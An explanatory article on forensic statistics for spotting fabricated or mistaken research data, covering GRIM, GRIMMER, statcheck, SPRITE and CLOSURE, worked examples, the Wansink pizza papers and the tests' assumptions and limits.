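# Forensic Statistics for Fabricated Research Data, and Whether AI Agents Can Apply It

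## What forensic statistics looks for in research data

In research, forensic statistics means examining published numbers, data files and images for signs that someone invented, altered or copied them. The techniques range from checking whether the groups in a table add up, to comparing long lists of digits with the pattern found in real measurements. Stanford University collects them under the name *Statistical Forensics*. James Heathers, a scientist who devised several of the techniques, calls the field forensic metascience (metascience is the scientific study of science).

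The clearest reason for checking research data comes from medicine, where treatment guidelines rest on clinical trials and a committee that trusts a bad trial passes the error on to patients. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, for instance, reversed its recommendation of the fetal pillow, an inflatable device for difficult caesarean births, after a trial of the device was retracted. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) note in *INSPECT-SR*, a checklist for spotting untrustworthy trials, that the retracted trial appears to contain statistical anomalies, some of them in the abstract.

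### Fabrication, falsification and honest error

Fabrication means inventing data. Falsification means altering, dropping or copying real data so that the record is false. The US Department of Health and Human Services counts both, along with plagiarism, as research misconduct in its *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a rule for the biomedical and behavioural research that the service funds. All the rule's requirements have applied since 1 January 2026. The definition excludes honest error, such as a mistyped figure or a spreadsheet column sorted without its neighbours.

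An honest error and a fabrication can look exactly alike in a published paper. To tell them apart, investigators need to know what the researcher did and why, which takes access to people and records. In *Honest Error* (2025), the department's Office of Research Integrity advises universities to compare the researcher's practices with those of the field, search other papers and grant applications for a pattern, and ask whether such a mistake is scientifically plausible. If there are many errors, investigators can ask whether most of them moved the data towards the hypothesis. A university must also determine whether any misconduct was intentional, knowing or reckless, but it may do so only in a full investigation, not in the inquiry that comes first.

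*Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool* (Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues, 2023) describes a wide middle ground between misconduct and good practice, usually called questionable research practices. These include selective reporting and poor handling of missing data. Some are deliberate and some inadvertent, and they can also produce unusual numbers.

### The numbers a paper prints

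Most papers report their data as a few summary statistics. Suppose five patients rate their pain from 0 to 10 and answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8. The sample size, written *n*, is 5. The mean is the total divided by the sample size, here 20 ÷ 5 = 4.

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. To calculate it, one squares each answer's distance from the mean, adds up the squares (4 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 16 = 22), divides by *n* − 1 and takes the square root: √(22 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.35. Five patients who all answered 4 would have the same mean and a standard deviation of zero.

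The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the "null hypothesis" (usually that there is no real difference to find) is correct. A p-value of 0.01 means that chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme one time in a hundred, not that the null hypothesis has a one per cent chance of being true. The American Statistical Association warned against that kind of reading in a 2016 statement, which the Wikipedia article *p-value* quotes. The mistake is especially serious in forensic work, where the null hypothesis is often that the data are genuine, because it makes a rare pattern look like near-certain fraud.

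### Impossible results and improbable ones

Forensic statistics looks for impossible results, which no data could have produced, and improbable ones, which genuine data would rarely produce. In *How Do We Deal With Seriously Problematic Research?* (2026), the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, who writes as Health Nerd, gives an example of an impossible result. If two people answer a question in whole numbers, their average cannot be 3.33, because half of a whole number ends in .0 or .5. As an example of an improbable result, Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2025), in *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, imagine a trial that compares its groups on ten characteristics before treatment and gets ten p-values that are all between 0.45 and 0.55.

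Chance cannot explain an impossible result. At least one printed number, or one assumption about how the researchers obtained it, must be wrong, but the check cannot show which. Bolland and colleagues found an example when they re-examined figures that Levayer and colleagues had extracted from 167 randomised trials, which assign people to treatment or comparison groups by chance, in four spine journals. One trial listed 9 smokers and 38 non-smokers, 47 people in all, among 43 participants. The trial report may contain a typing error, or Levayer and colleagues may have miscopied the table. Bolland and colleagues list both explanations alongside impossible data.

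Their wider count shows why the direction of a discrepancy matters. For 51 of 929 characteristics, the groups did not sum to the number of participants. In 40 of these, the sum was too low, which a few missing answers can explain. In the other 11 it was too high, five times by just one person.

A careful checker therefore tries to rule out innocent explanations one at a time. If one person skipped a question, a mean that is impossible for 20 people may be possible for the 19 who answered. Meyerowitz-Katz describes how Matthew Jané and Kutenda Mvududu audited three trials of exercise as a treatment for depression. They checked the printed figures using every possible sample size and still found some that were impossible.

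Improbable results need a longer argument because a checker must first describe how genuine data behave. In the example of the ten p-values, if chance alone decided who entered which group and the characteristics are continuous measurements such as weight, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that one falls between 0.45 and 0.55 is therefore 0.1, and if the characteristics are independent, the probability that all ten do is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

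Real characteristics are seldom independent (heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure, for example), so the true probability is larger. Yes-or-no characteristics such as smoking are also a problem in small trials, because their p-values can take only a few values and so do not spread evenly. Bolland and colleagues discuss a trial of 30 people where such details mattered. Levayer and colleagues had combined its p-values from a standard test and got 0.996, a sign that the groups were suspiciously alike. With a test better suited to small numbers they got 0.92, which was within their limits and reassured them. Bolland and colleagues were less reassured, because ten of the eleven individual p-values behind the 0.92 lay between 0.49 and 0.85.

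Specialists disagree about how strongly an improbable result supports an accusation of fabrication. Pitt and Hill, in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Data* (2013), hold that a sufficiently unlikely pattern may be convincing evidence of fabrication when no alternative explanation exists. They ran the same tests on other data sets as controls, to check whether ordinary data in the field look just as strange. Bolland and colleagues are more sceptical of such claims. They write that outlying results have many possible explanations, of which fabrication is perhaps the least likely, and that nobody should infer fraud, or its absence, from publications alone. Someone with the laboratory's files and a set of controls can sometimes rule out the alternatives, as Pitt and Hill require, but someone with only the printed paper rarely can, so the sceptics have the better case for that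 reader.

### Summary statistics, raw data and images

The problems a checker can find depend on the data available. Hunter and colleagues gathered 120 integrity checks for randomised trials from the literature. Of these, 54 need only published information, 48 need the raw data (the individual measurements behind the summary statistics), and 18 can be done with published information but work better with raw data.

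The first level of checking requires only a copy of the paper. GRIM and GRIMMER test whether a printed mean or standard deviation is possible, and SPRITE and CLOSURE reconstruct data sets that could have produced it. The Carlisle method tests whether the groups in a trial were too alike or too different at the start. Wilkinson and colleagues included checks of this sort in INSPECT-SR, which has 21 questions, 11 of them about results, and requires no raw data or advanced statistics. Forty people who tried a draft took a median of 45 minutes per trial. These checks can miss fabricated data, because anyone who invents a whole spreadsheet and calculates the averages correctly will print consistent figures.

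Raw data allow many more checks. A checker can look for copied rows, compare the digits with Benford's law (the tendency of small leading digits to dominate many natural data sets), or test whether measurements that should be correlated are. Hunter and colleagues cite figures from the journal *Anaesthesia*, where an examiner detected false data in 2% of submitted trials without raw data and 44% of those with it. The two percentages come from different sets of trials, so better detection may not account for the whole gap, but a twentyfold difference is hard to explain without it.

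In their pilot, Hunter and colleagues found at least one possible problem in 57 of 73 trials of newborn care with raw data. Most were minor or genuine errors, which the trial investigators helped to resolve, and the team excluded only three trials from its analyses. One reason for exclusion was that variables that should correlate strongly did not.

The obstacle at this level is getting the raw data, which authors usually hold. Journals are in a good position to ask for them. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that when *Anaesthesia* requested raw data during peer review over nine months, authors supplied them for 59 of 68 trials (87%), even though most of the manuscripts had made no statement about sharing data. For six trials (9%), authors reported errors in their own manuscripts before anyone else had checked anything. Bramley suspects that authors have a stronger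 incentive to comply while a journal is still deciding on their paper than after publication.

Images are the third kind of material, and checking them mainly requires a trained eye. Motulsky's *Book Review*, a review of Heathers's textbook on the field, contrasts statistical inconsistencies, which take calculation to detect, with manipulated images, which an experienced viewer can spot. Typical examples are hand-drawn graphs and duplicated western blots, the images of dark bands that biologists use to show that a protein is present. A checker can work from the published figures, though small or compressed ones hide detail, and the original image files help settle doubtful cases.

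### What checkers aim at, and who they are

Heathers's textbook *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (2025), which Motulsky reviewed, describes the field's purpose as adjusting trust in a piece of research by testing whether its parts are consistent with each other. Heathers says the analysis is not designed to "find fraud". Fraud does turn up, and he calls it "simply the loudest consequence" in a passage that Polytechnique Insights' *How to spot errors in medical research publications* reproduces.

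Wilkinson and colleagues take the same approach with INSPECT-SR. They look for "problematic" trials, which raise serious questions about the trustworthiness of the data or findings, whether the cause is misconduct or a critical mistake. They tell users not to treat the tool as a diagnostic test for fraud or a recorded concern as an accusation. This restraint is fair to authors, and it is also practical, because a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know whether the trial is reliable, and an investigation can determine the cause of any problem later.

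Volunteers do much of the checking, and few editors act on what they find. Meyerowitz-Katz has posted around a hundred comments on PubPeer, a public forum for criticism of published papers, and fewer than one in ten has led to any editorial action. Jané and Mvududu are trying a more organised approach with their project, Audit Clinical Evidence, which began with the three exercise trials. Besides the impossible figures, they found that the three papers describe the same groups of people. The trials had only 74 citations, but systematic reviews, which pool all the studies on a question, had included them, and those reviews fed into 22 guideline documents. Meyerowitz-Katz considers the trials useless as evidence and writes that nobody can say for sure whether they took place.

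Journals and systematic reviewers can screen trials before publishing them or including them in a review. *Anaesthesia* decided in 2016 to screen every randomised trial it receives with the Carlisle method, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, a survey of trials that uses the same approach. Wilkinson and colleagues want two reviewers to apply INSPECT-SR independently to each trial that qualifies for a review. The reviewers would exclude trials that raise serious concerns, and would run the analysis with and without trials that raise milder ones.

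Paid work on the problem is rarer. In June 2025 the Center for Scientific Integrity, the American non-profit behind the news site Retraction Watch, launched the Medical Evidence Project with Heathers as director. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave it $900,000 over two years. The staff focus on papers that could harm patients by influencing treatment guidelines.

On his blog, jamesclaims, Heathers explained that the project would not wait for universities and journals, which he considers slow and unaccountable. Its staff write a report, pay for a review of it if the matter is serious, and go straight to the press. Heathers took the model from computer security, where researchers publish software flaws so that potential victims know as much as attackers do. Because the public may hear of a flaw in the data before anyone with the power to secure laboratory records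 has investigated its cause, such a report has to keep to what the numbers can support.

The project's visible output after a year was small. Its editor, Alice Dreger, told Polytechnique Insights that the team had always planned to spend the first year building a system to decide which papers deserve deep analysis. The team has released one tool, GRIM-U, which finds impossible p-values in the Mann–Whitney U test, a test that compares two groups by ranking their values. Dreger said the project still faces legal limits on collecting papers automatically and difficulty tuning the software to avoid wrongly flagging genuine results.

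Much of this work is repetitive, so it suits an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps, reading files, running code and using tools. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that AI tools could one day check results that human reviewers have no time for, provided the tools meet acceptable standards. Alison Avenell, who co-authored the INSPECT-SR checklist and the spine-trial study, has a British research grant to explore how language models might help with the checklist.

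## Means and standard deviations that cannot occur: GRIM and GRIMMER

Two whole-number answers cannot average 3.33, and the same kind of limit applies to larger groups. The total of ten such answers is a whole number, so their mean can only move in steps of 0.1 and cannot be 3.45. The size of the step is called the granularity of the mean. Brown and Heathers (2016) used this fact in *The GRIM test* to build a check that needs only a printed mean, a sample size and a calculator. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

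### Which means are possible

Suppose *N* people each give a whole-number answer and a paper prints their mean, *M*, to *D* decimal places. Before rounding, the mean was at least *M* − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ and less than *M* + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ. Multiplying both limits by *N* gives the range in which the total must lie:

(*M* − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) × *N* ≤ total < (*M* + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) × *N*

If the range contains no whole number, nobody could have obtained that mean from *N* whole numbers.

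Brown and Heathers illustrate the GRIM test with an invented experiment in which 28 students drink Kool-Aid and then rate, from 1 to 7, how far they believe that pigs can fly. The printed mean is 5.19. For a mean to round to 5.19, the ratings must add up to between 5.185 × 28 = 145.18 and 5.195 × 28 = 145.46. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total must be one too, and no whole number lies in that range. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so 5.19 is impossible. Neither the number of points on the scale nor the part of the mean before the decimal point affects the result.

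The same formula gives the power of the test. For a mean printed to two decimals, the range is *N* × 0.01 wide, and whole numbers are 1 apart, so a mean picked at random has a chance of about *N*/100 of passing and 1 − *N*/100 of failing. A mean invented for 28 people without doing the arithmetic would fail 72% of the time, and six such means would all pass only about once in 2,000 attempts. With 75 people, each invented mean passes three times out of four, and all six pass 17.8% of the time. At 100 people the range is exactly 1 wide, so it always contains a whole number and every mean passes.

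GRIM can check larger samples when a figure is reported to more decimals. A percentage with one decimal is equivalent to a fraction with three, so GRIM can check it for samples of up to 1,000. In an exercise from Brown and Heathers, a paper reports that 29.1% of 847 people agreed with a statement. The number who agreed would have to lie between 246.05 and 246.90, a range that contains no whole number, so the percentage is impossible.

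Many questionnaires ask several questions and average the answers into one score per person. If each score averages *k* questions, the mean across people is a whole-number total divided by *kN*, so the checker replaces *N* with *kN*. Had the 28 students answered three questions about flying pigs, the total would cover 84 answers and have to lie between 435.54 and 436.38. A total of 436 fits, so 5.19 is a possible mean. Averaging quickly weakens the test, since a five-question average from 25 people is tested like a single question put to 125. If the paper instead adds up each person's answers and reports the mean sum, the checker keeps *N*.

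### From means to standard deviations

A mean can pass GRIM while the standard deviation beside it is impossible. Anaya (2016) discovered this in *The GRIMMER test* by using a computer to list the variances (squared standard deviations) of many small sets of whole numbers. The decimal parts of the variances repeated in a fixed pattern, and each decimal part occurred only with certain means. Allard replaced the lists with a short derivation in 2018.

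Call the total of the answers *T* and the standard deviation *s*. The usual formula for the standard deviation can be rearranged to give the sum of the squared answers:

sum of squares = (*N* − 1) × *s*² + *T*² ÷ *N*

The sum of squares must be a whole number because every answer is one. It must also be odd if *T* is odd and even if *T* is even. An answer *x* and its square differ by *x*² − *x* = *x*(*x* − 1), which is always even because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. The two sums therefore also differ by an even number.

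Take 20 people with a mean of 2.35. GRIM puts the total between 46.9 and 47.1, so it is 47, and *T*² ÷ *N* is 110.45. Rounding means that a printed standard deviation of 1.37 could have been anything from 1.365 to 1.375, which gives a range for the sum of squares:

| Printed standard deviation | Range for the sum of squares | Whole number in the range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 145.85 to 146.37 | 146 | Impossible: 146 is even and 47 is odd |
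| 1.38 | 146.37 to 146.90 | None | Impossible |
| 1.39 | 146.90 to 147.42 | 147 | Possible |

Eight 1s, three 2s, five 3s, two 4s and two 5s produce the figures in the last row.

If a paper prints its mean to only one decimal, several totals may be possible, and the checker has to try each one. *GRIMMER basics*, a guide to the R package scrutiny, works through a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 2.05 from 25 people. The total could be 64, 65 or 66, and the matching sums of squares are 265, 270 and 275. Each sum of squares should be even if its total is even and odd if its total is odd, but none of the three fits. For a score that averages *k* questions, the checker first multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by *k*, which turns every person's score back into a whole number.

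In small samples, GRIMMER catches many impossible results that pass GRIM. Allard ran every combination of a mean from 1 to 7, a standard deviation from 0 to 4 and a sample size from 5 to 50, and about half of the pairs that had passed GRIM failed GRIMMER. Large standard deviations weaken the test, because taking a square root brings neighbouring values closer together until they round to the same figure. In Anaya's simulations, 56% of GRIM-consistent pairs still failed at a sample size of 99 if the standard deviation was below 1. With standard deviations above 2, none failed once the sample size reached 51.

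The calculation also depends on which standard deviation the paper reports. Most software divides by *N* − 1, but NumPy, a widely used Python library, divides by *N* by default. Checking software can also be wrong. The manual page for *grimmer map seq* in the scrutiny package carried a warning that a bug in the odd-or-even step could make the software reject possible values.

Neither GRIM nor GRIMMER takes the ends of the scale into account, so a mean of 0.0 on a scale from 1 to 7 passes both. Allard advises checkers to also try rebuilding the raw data with SPRITE or a similar program.

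### What the impossible means turned out to be

Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 articles that contained the word "Likert", a common kind of rating scale, and were published in three leading psychology journals between 2011 and 2015. Most had samples too large or data of the wrong type for the test, which left 71. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several.

Brown and Heathers then requested the data for the 21 most worrying articles. Eight researchers sent data sets, and a ninth checked the sample size and confirmed that it was wrong. Brown and Heathers found reporting errors in all nine cases, and in eight of them the errors concerned the figures GRIM had flagged.

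Most of the causes were mundane. Some authors had excluded participants from the analysis but not from the printed count. One had copied the wrong numbers out of the statistics program. Another had selected the wrong cells in an Excel formula, so one group's mean and standard deviation were included in the next group's calculation as if they were two more participants. In one article, Brown and Heathers had misread a multi-question average as a single question, although the article had other errors.

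Nine cases are too few to show what usually causes an impossible mean, and they are a favourable selection. Of the other twelve authors, five refused, two never replied, one could not be traced, and four agreed to help but did not. People with something to hide are presumably more common in that group than among those who shared their data. Still, the nine cases show that GRIM finds real errors and that carelessness causes many of them. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of anomaly tests in psychology, also treats carelessness as the likely explanation and dishonesty as a rare one.

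In the preprint of *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers illustrate how someone might cheat. They explain that the flying-pigs researchers really obtained means of 4.79 and 4.27, with a p-value of 0.17, and then moved each mean by 0.40 to get a significant result. The supposedly true mean of 4.27 is also impossible, because the group had 27 people and their total would have to be a whole number between 115.16 and 115.43.

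A checker with only the printed paper can sometimes tell a typing error from an altered result by comparing the mean with the test statistic. Statistics programs calculate the test statistic from the raw data, so mistyping a mean leaves the statistic unchanged, and the two no longer agree. Brown and Heathers give the example of two groups of 44 with means of 5.36 and 4.77 and a *t* statistic of 2.31. If someone types 5.63 for 5.36, GRIM rejects the mean, and recalculating *t* from the printed figures gives 3.36 instead of 2.31, which points to a typing error. If the printed *t* agrees exactly with an impossible mean, someone may have chosen the means and entered them into an online calculator, which is more worrying.

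### The pizza papers

The best-known use of the two tests concerns Brian Wansink, a Cornell University professor famous for research on eating habits. In late 2016 he wrote a blog post about a visiting researcher who had published several papers from a study of diners at an Italian buffet after its original hypothesis failed. Readers objected that searching a data set until a result turns up tends to produce chance findings.

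Jordan Anaya, Tim van der Zee and Nicholas Brown then checked the four buffet papers. According to a press account reproduced in Legally Sociable's *Using a GRIM method to find unlikely published results* (2017), the papers contained impossible figures throughout. In their published analysis, *Statistical heartburn*, the three researchers counted roughly 150 inconsistencies, allowing doubtful values to be rounded either way. They also found sample sizes that differed within and between the papers.

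One of the impossible pairs is the example in Allard's derivation. Eighteen diners rated how guilty they felt about the amount they had eaten, with a mean of 3.44 and a standard deviation of 2.47. If the ratings are whole numbers, their total must be 62 and their sum of squares 317, but a total and a sum of squares must be either both even or both odd.

Cornell at first concluded, in April 2017, that the errors did not amount to scientific misconduct. After a longer investigation by a faculty committee, the university announced in September 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting of research data, problematic statistical techniques, failure to document and preserve research results, and inappropriate authorship. He resigned, and the JAMA group of medical journals retracted six of his papers the same week. Wansink disputed the interpretation and said there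 had been no fraud and no intentional misreporting. The granularity tests had given outsiders a reason to ask for the records, but they could not have detected the problems with data handling and authorship that the committee found.

### Five assumptions, and a dispute about smell

More people are about to use these tests. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, plans to require the INSPECT-SR checks in its reviews, according to the University of Zurich's *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics*. Misuse is therefore a growing concern. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, a commentary posted in July 2026, argues that GRIM is valid only if five things are true: the scores are whole numbers, the printed mean is a direct average of them, the sample size is the right one for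 that mean, the number of decimals is known, and the mean was rounded in the usual way.

The commentary treats a breach of the whole-number assumption as the most serious, because a GRIM failure then has no value as evidence. It contrasts two measures from comments on a trial of a psychological therapy for depression. A symptom checklist had a mean of 56.47 among ten patients, which is impossible if each patient's score was a whole number, since the mean of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place. A quality-of-life index in the same discussion may have been weighted or averaged from fractions, and GRIM cannot test such a figure. Age is often ambiguous, because researchers may record it in completed years or calculate it from a date of birth, and papers seldom say which.

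If the sample size or the number of decimals is uncertain, the test result depends on the values assumed. A few missing answers change *N*, as the requests for data had already shown. A mean reported as 3.4 for 16 people passes if it was rounded to one decimal, because the total could be 54 or 55. If the mean was 3.40 and the table dropped the last zero, it fails, because the total would have to lie between 54.32 and 54.48, and no whole number does.

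The rounding method matters when a mean ends exactly in 5. Thirteen divided by eight is 1.625, which most people round to 1.63, but some software rounds to the nearest even digit and returns 1.62. Brown and Heathers accepted both. The commentary applies the stricter rule and calls a near miss a "borderline failure". Its example is a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, where two groups of 40 had mean scores of 5.67 and 5.77. A commenter on PubPeer described these means as impossible, and the journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values. Yet 227 ÷ 40 is 5.675 and 231 ÷ 40 is 5.775, so the means would be possible if the authors had cut off the last digit instead of rounding. Brown and Heathers's rule is safer for anyone who plans to make a public accusation.

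A dispute in *Archives of Sexual Behavior* centred on the assumption about direct averages. In 2020 Wisman and Shrira published experiments suggesting that men can process the smell of women's sexual arousal. The samples were small and the effects looked large. Sakaluk replied with a forensic analysis that used GRIM, SPRITE and other checks, and treated each attractiveness score as one whole-number rating per participant. If the scores were recorded that way, several of the reported means were impossible.

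Wisman and Shrira answered that Sakaluk had used the wrong denominator. Each score was the average of two or three ratings of the same odour, such as how pleasant and how sexy it was, so the correct denominator was 2*N* or 3*N*. With that correction, some of the means flagged as impossible became possible. The reply was right about those means, and the mistake was easy to make. The correction does not affect the doubts about small samples and large effects, which do not depend on GRIM.

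The commentary recommends stating the assumptions along with the result, for example by saying that the mean is inconsistent *if* the variable was scored in whole numbers and *N* is correct. That wording would have suited the smell dispute well. Checking whether the assumptions hold usually means reading the methods section closely, which takes a person or an AI agent much longer than the arithmetic.

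### Recomputed and impossible p-values

Statcheck, a program often mentioned together with GRIM, looks for a different kind of error. When psychologists report a significance test, they usually print the test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends mainly on the sample size) and the p-value. The first two determine the third, so statcheck extracts all three from the text of an article, recalculates the p-value and compares it with the printed one. For example, it flags "*t*(53) = 1.40, *p* = .04" because the correct p-value is 0.17. Statcheck tests p-values and GRIM tests means, so a paper can pass one check and fail the other.

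Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on psychology articles from 1985 to 2013 for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. Of the 16,695 articles with usable results, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had a grossly inconsistent one, meaning that recalculating it changed whether the result was statistically significant. Only 9.7% of individual p-values were inconsistent, and 1.4% grossly so, but an article with dozens of tests has many chances to contain an error.

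When statcheck finds an inconsistency, the error may not be in the p-value. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* used statcheck on 173 articles and found inconsistencies in 67. It excluded one further article in which all 15 chi-squared tests were inconsistent, nine of them grossly. One test was reported with a chi-squared of 9.8, 120 degrees of freedom and a p-value of .002, but the recalculated p-value was 1. The researchers suspected that the degrees of freedom might be wrong, and a chi-squared of 9.8 with one degree of freedom does give .002. A single misunderstanding about how to report degrees of freedom could explain all 15 inconsistencies.

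In validation studies cited in *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, statcheck found more than 83% of real inconsistencies and passed more than 96% of correct results. It has trouble with results not printed in American Psychological Association format, and it often misreads chi-squared tests. Böschen criticized the program in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024), and Nuijten replied in 2025 that it does what it is designed to do. If statcheck could not extract an article's statistics, a clean report is little evidence that they are correct.

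A study flagged by GRIM or a similar tool calls for a closer look or a request for data before anyone excludes it from a review, because a printing error doesn't necessarily make the study's conclusion wrong. Springer Nature Communities' *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* describes a small trial of excluding flagged studies. The organisers took eight studies of whether tiredness from self-control leads to unethical behaviour, and removed the four that statcheck or GRIM had flagged. The average effect rose from 0.22 to 0.55, because three of the four had found effects in the opposite direction. Nothing suggests that the larger figure is more accurate. In *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a review of a drug for arthritis in rodents, GRIM flagged seven of eleven studies, and leaving them out barely changed the results.

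GRIM-U, the Medical Evidence Project's tool for the Mann–Whitney test, applies the idea of granularity to p-values. The test measures how unusual the division of ranks between two groups is, and small groups allow few divisions. According to lecture notes from McGill University, two groups of three animals allow only 20, all equally likely if the treatment does nothing. The most extreme result, in which every animal in one group outranks every animal in the other, therefore has a two-sided p-value of 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. The only other possible exact values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, so an exact p-value of 0.03 is impossible.

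Software does not always calculate an exact p-value by counting the divisions. *On Integer partitions* (2024) notes that R and another statistics program, JMP, switch to an approximation based on the bell curve when two measurements are tied, even in small samples. For the most extreme result in two groups of three, the approximation gives about 0.0495 without a small adjustment and 0.081 with it. A checker therefore has to calculate the p-value by each method before calling a printed figure impossible.

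James Heathers and David Robert Grimes, who devised GRIM-U, examined the only published study, in six rats, of a device for joining blood vessels. They concluded that the main p-values were inconsistent or impossible and that some secondary results could not be reproduced, Retraction Watch reported in January 2026. The surgeon who developed the device did not respond to requests for comment. The journal's publisher said that it does not discuss individual authors but reviews any indication of wrongdoing. Retraction Watch reported no official finding. Gabriel Crone, a graduate student in Toronto who has published on Heathers's methods, called the anomalies "somewhat concerning" but said nobody could determine their cause without the raw data or more detail on how the authors ran the tests.

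## Rebuilding possible data sets from summary statistics: SPRITE and CLOSURE

A mean of 2.35 and a standard deviation of 1.39 from 20 people pass both GRIM and GRIMMER, but these tests don't show what the individual answers were. Reconstruction programs search for raw data that match the reported statistics, which helps when authors do not share the real data. *Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such program, SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques). It needs the mean, the standard deviation, the sample size and the lowest and highest possible answers.

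### Moving answers in pairs

SPRITE starts with random answers that have the right total but an arbitrary standard deviation. It then repeatedly moves one answer up a point and another down a point, which keeps the mean the same. It moves the two answers apart if the standard deviation is too small and closer together if it is too large. The search ends when the standard deviation rounds to the printed value or SPRITE reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

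In the example, the answers must add up to 47. Suppose the program starts with seven 1s, five 2s, four 3s, two 4s and two 5s. The total is right, but the standard deviation is 1.35, slightly too low. Changing two of the 3s into a 2 and a 4 keeps the total at 47 and raises the standard deviation to 1.39, so the data set now fits.

This swap works because it raises the sum of squared answers from 145 to 147, the sum needed for the standard deviation to round to 1.39. Two 3s contribute 9 + 9 = 18, while a 2 and a 4 contribute 4 + 16 = 20. Turning a 3 and a 4 into a 2 and a 5 would have added 4 and made the standard deviation too high, at 1.42. In general, lowering an answer *a* by one point and raising an equal or larger answer *b* by one point adds 2(*b* − *a*) + 2. This is always an even number, so the swaps can never reach 146, the sum that GRIMMER rules out.

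### The eight data sets that fit

Running the search again from other starting points turns up other data sets. For this example there are exactly eight:

| 1s | 2s | 3s | 4s | 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the top row the group looks divided, with nine people at 1 and seven at 4. In the bottom row most people answered 1 or 2 and three chose 5. But in all eight sets, between six and nine people answered 1, and between three and seven answered 4 or 5. A reader can therefore work out, without seeing the raw data, that between 15% and 35% of the group agreed with the statement.

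Some algebra shows that the list is complete. Writing *n*₁ for the number of people who answered 1, and so on, the printed figures give three equations:

*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ + *n*₄ + *n*₅ = 20

*n*₁ + 2*n*₂ + 3*n*₃ + 4*n*₄ + 5*n*₅ = 47

*n*₁ + 4*n*₂ + 9*n*₃ + 16*n*₄ + 25*n*₅ = 147

Only eight sets of non-negative whole numbers satisfy all three equations. A program called CORVIDS solves equations of this kind. Its co-author Wood (2018) explains in *CORVIDS* that it finds one solution and a set of transformations that lead to all the others. Here, two exchanges, applied in either direction, connect all eight rows. One swaps a 1 and three 3s for three 2s and a 4, and the other swaps a 2 and three 4s for three 3s and a 5. Neither changes the total or the sum of squares.

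A scale from 1 to 3 has only three unknown counts, so three exact equations leave one solution. Wood tried CORVIDS on a study that scored pedestrians from 1 to 3 in six conditions. The program took about two minutes and found a single data set for each condition. Wood's reconstruction matched the raw data, which the researcher had shared. But few published scales are that short, and extra solutions appeared when Wood allowed more room for rounding.

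### Sampling some data sets or listing them all

SPRITE searches at random, so it can miss data sets that fit the summary statistics. CLOSURE (complete listing of original samples of underlying raw evidence) finds all of them. It builds each data set one answer at a time and abandons a partial set once its total or spread is bound to end up too large. Nathanael Larigaldie wrote the algorithm in Python. Docs.rs' *closure-core 1.0.0*, the documentation for a much faster version, credits Claude 3.5, Anthropic's language model, with most of the translated code.

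Finding every possible data set takes more computing time than finding some of them. If the order of the answers is ignored, 20 people can fill in a five-point scale in 10,626 ways, and 100 people can fill in a seven-point scale in about 1.7 billion. In tests by Heathers and colleagues on a 1-to-7 scale, SPRITE's run time rose roughly in proportion to the sample size, up to 99 people, while CORVIDS's rose exponentially. SPRITE usually finds many solutions within seconds for samples below 1,000.

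CLOSURE is much faster than CORVIDS, but it can still have trouble when too many data sets match. *Package {unsum}* (Jung, 2026), the manual for an R package that runs both SPRITE and CLOSURE, gives an example with 70 people, a 1-to-5 scale, a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.7, for which CLOSURE finds 2,492 data sets. With 120 people and a 1-to-7 scale, the same mean and standard deviation produce more than two billion individual answers, or at least 17 million data sets. A checker who only wants to know whether the figures are possible can set the program to stop at the first match.

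Heathers and colleagues warn against treating the share of reconstructed data sets with some feature as a probability. If only one of 50 SPRITE solutions includes a 36-year-old, that does not mean there is a 2% chance that a 36-year-old took part, partly because SPRITE returns some solutions more often than others. Shares of a complete list are not probabilities either, because the list counts every data set once, even though some can arise in more ways than others. Twenty people could produce the sixth row of the table in 336 times as many ways as the fourth, counting each assignment of answers to people separately.

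### Impossible, implausible or ordinary

If the paper in the example had reported a standard deviation of 1.95 instead of 1.39, the figure would pass GRIMMER. But on a scale from 1 to 5, the largest standard deviation that 20 people with a mean of 2.35 can have is 1.90, so a checker could conclude that no data set on that scale fits the reported figures.

A failed SPRITE search is weaker evidence, since the program may have missed a solution. Heathers and colleagues advise confirming the result with CORVIDS, and CLOSURE now runs the same check faster.

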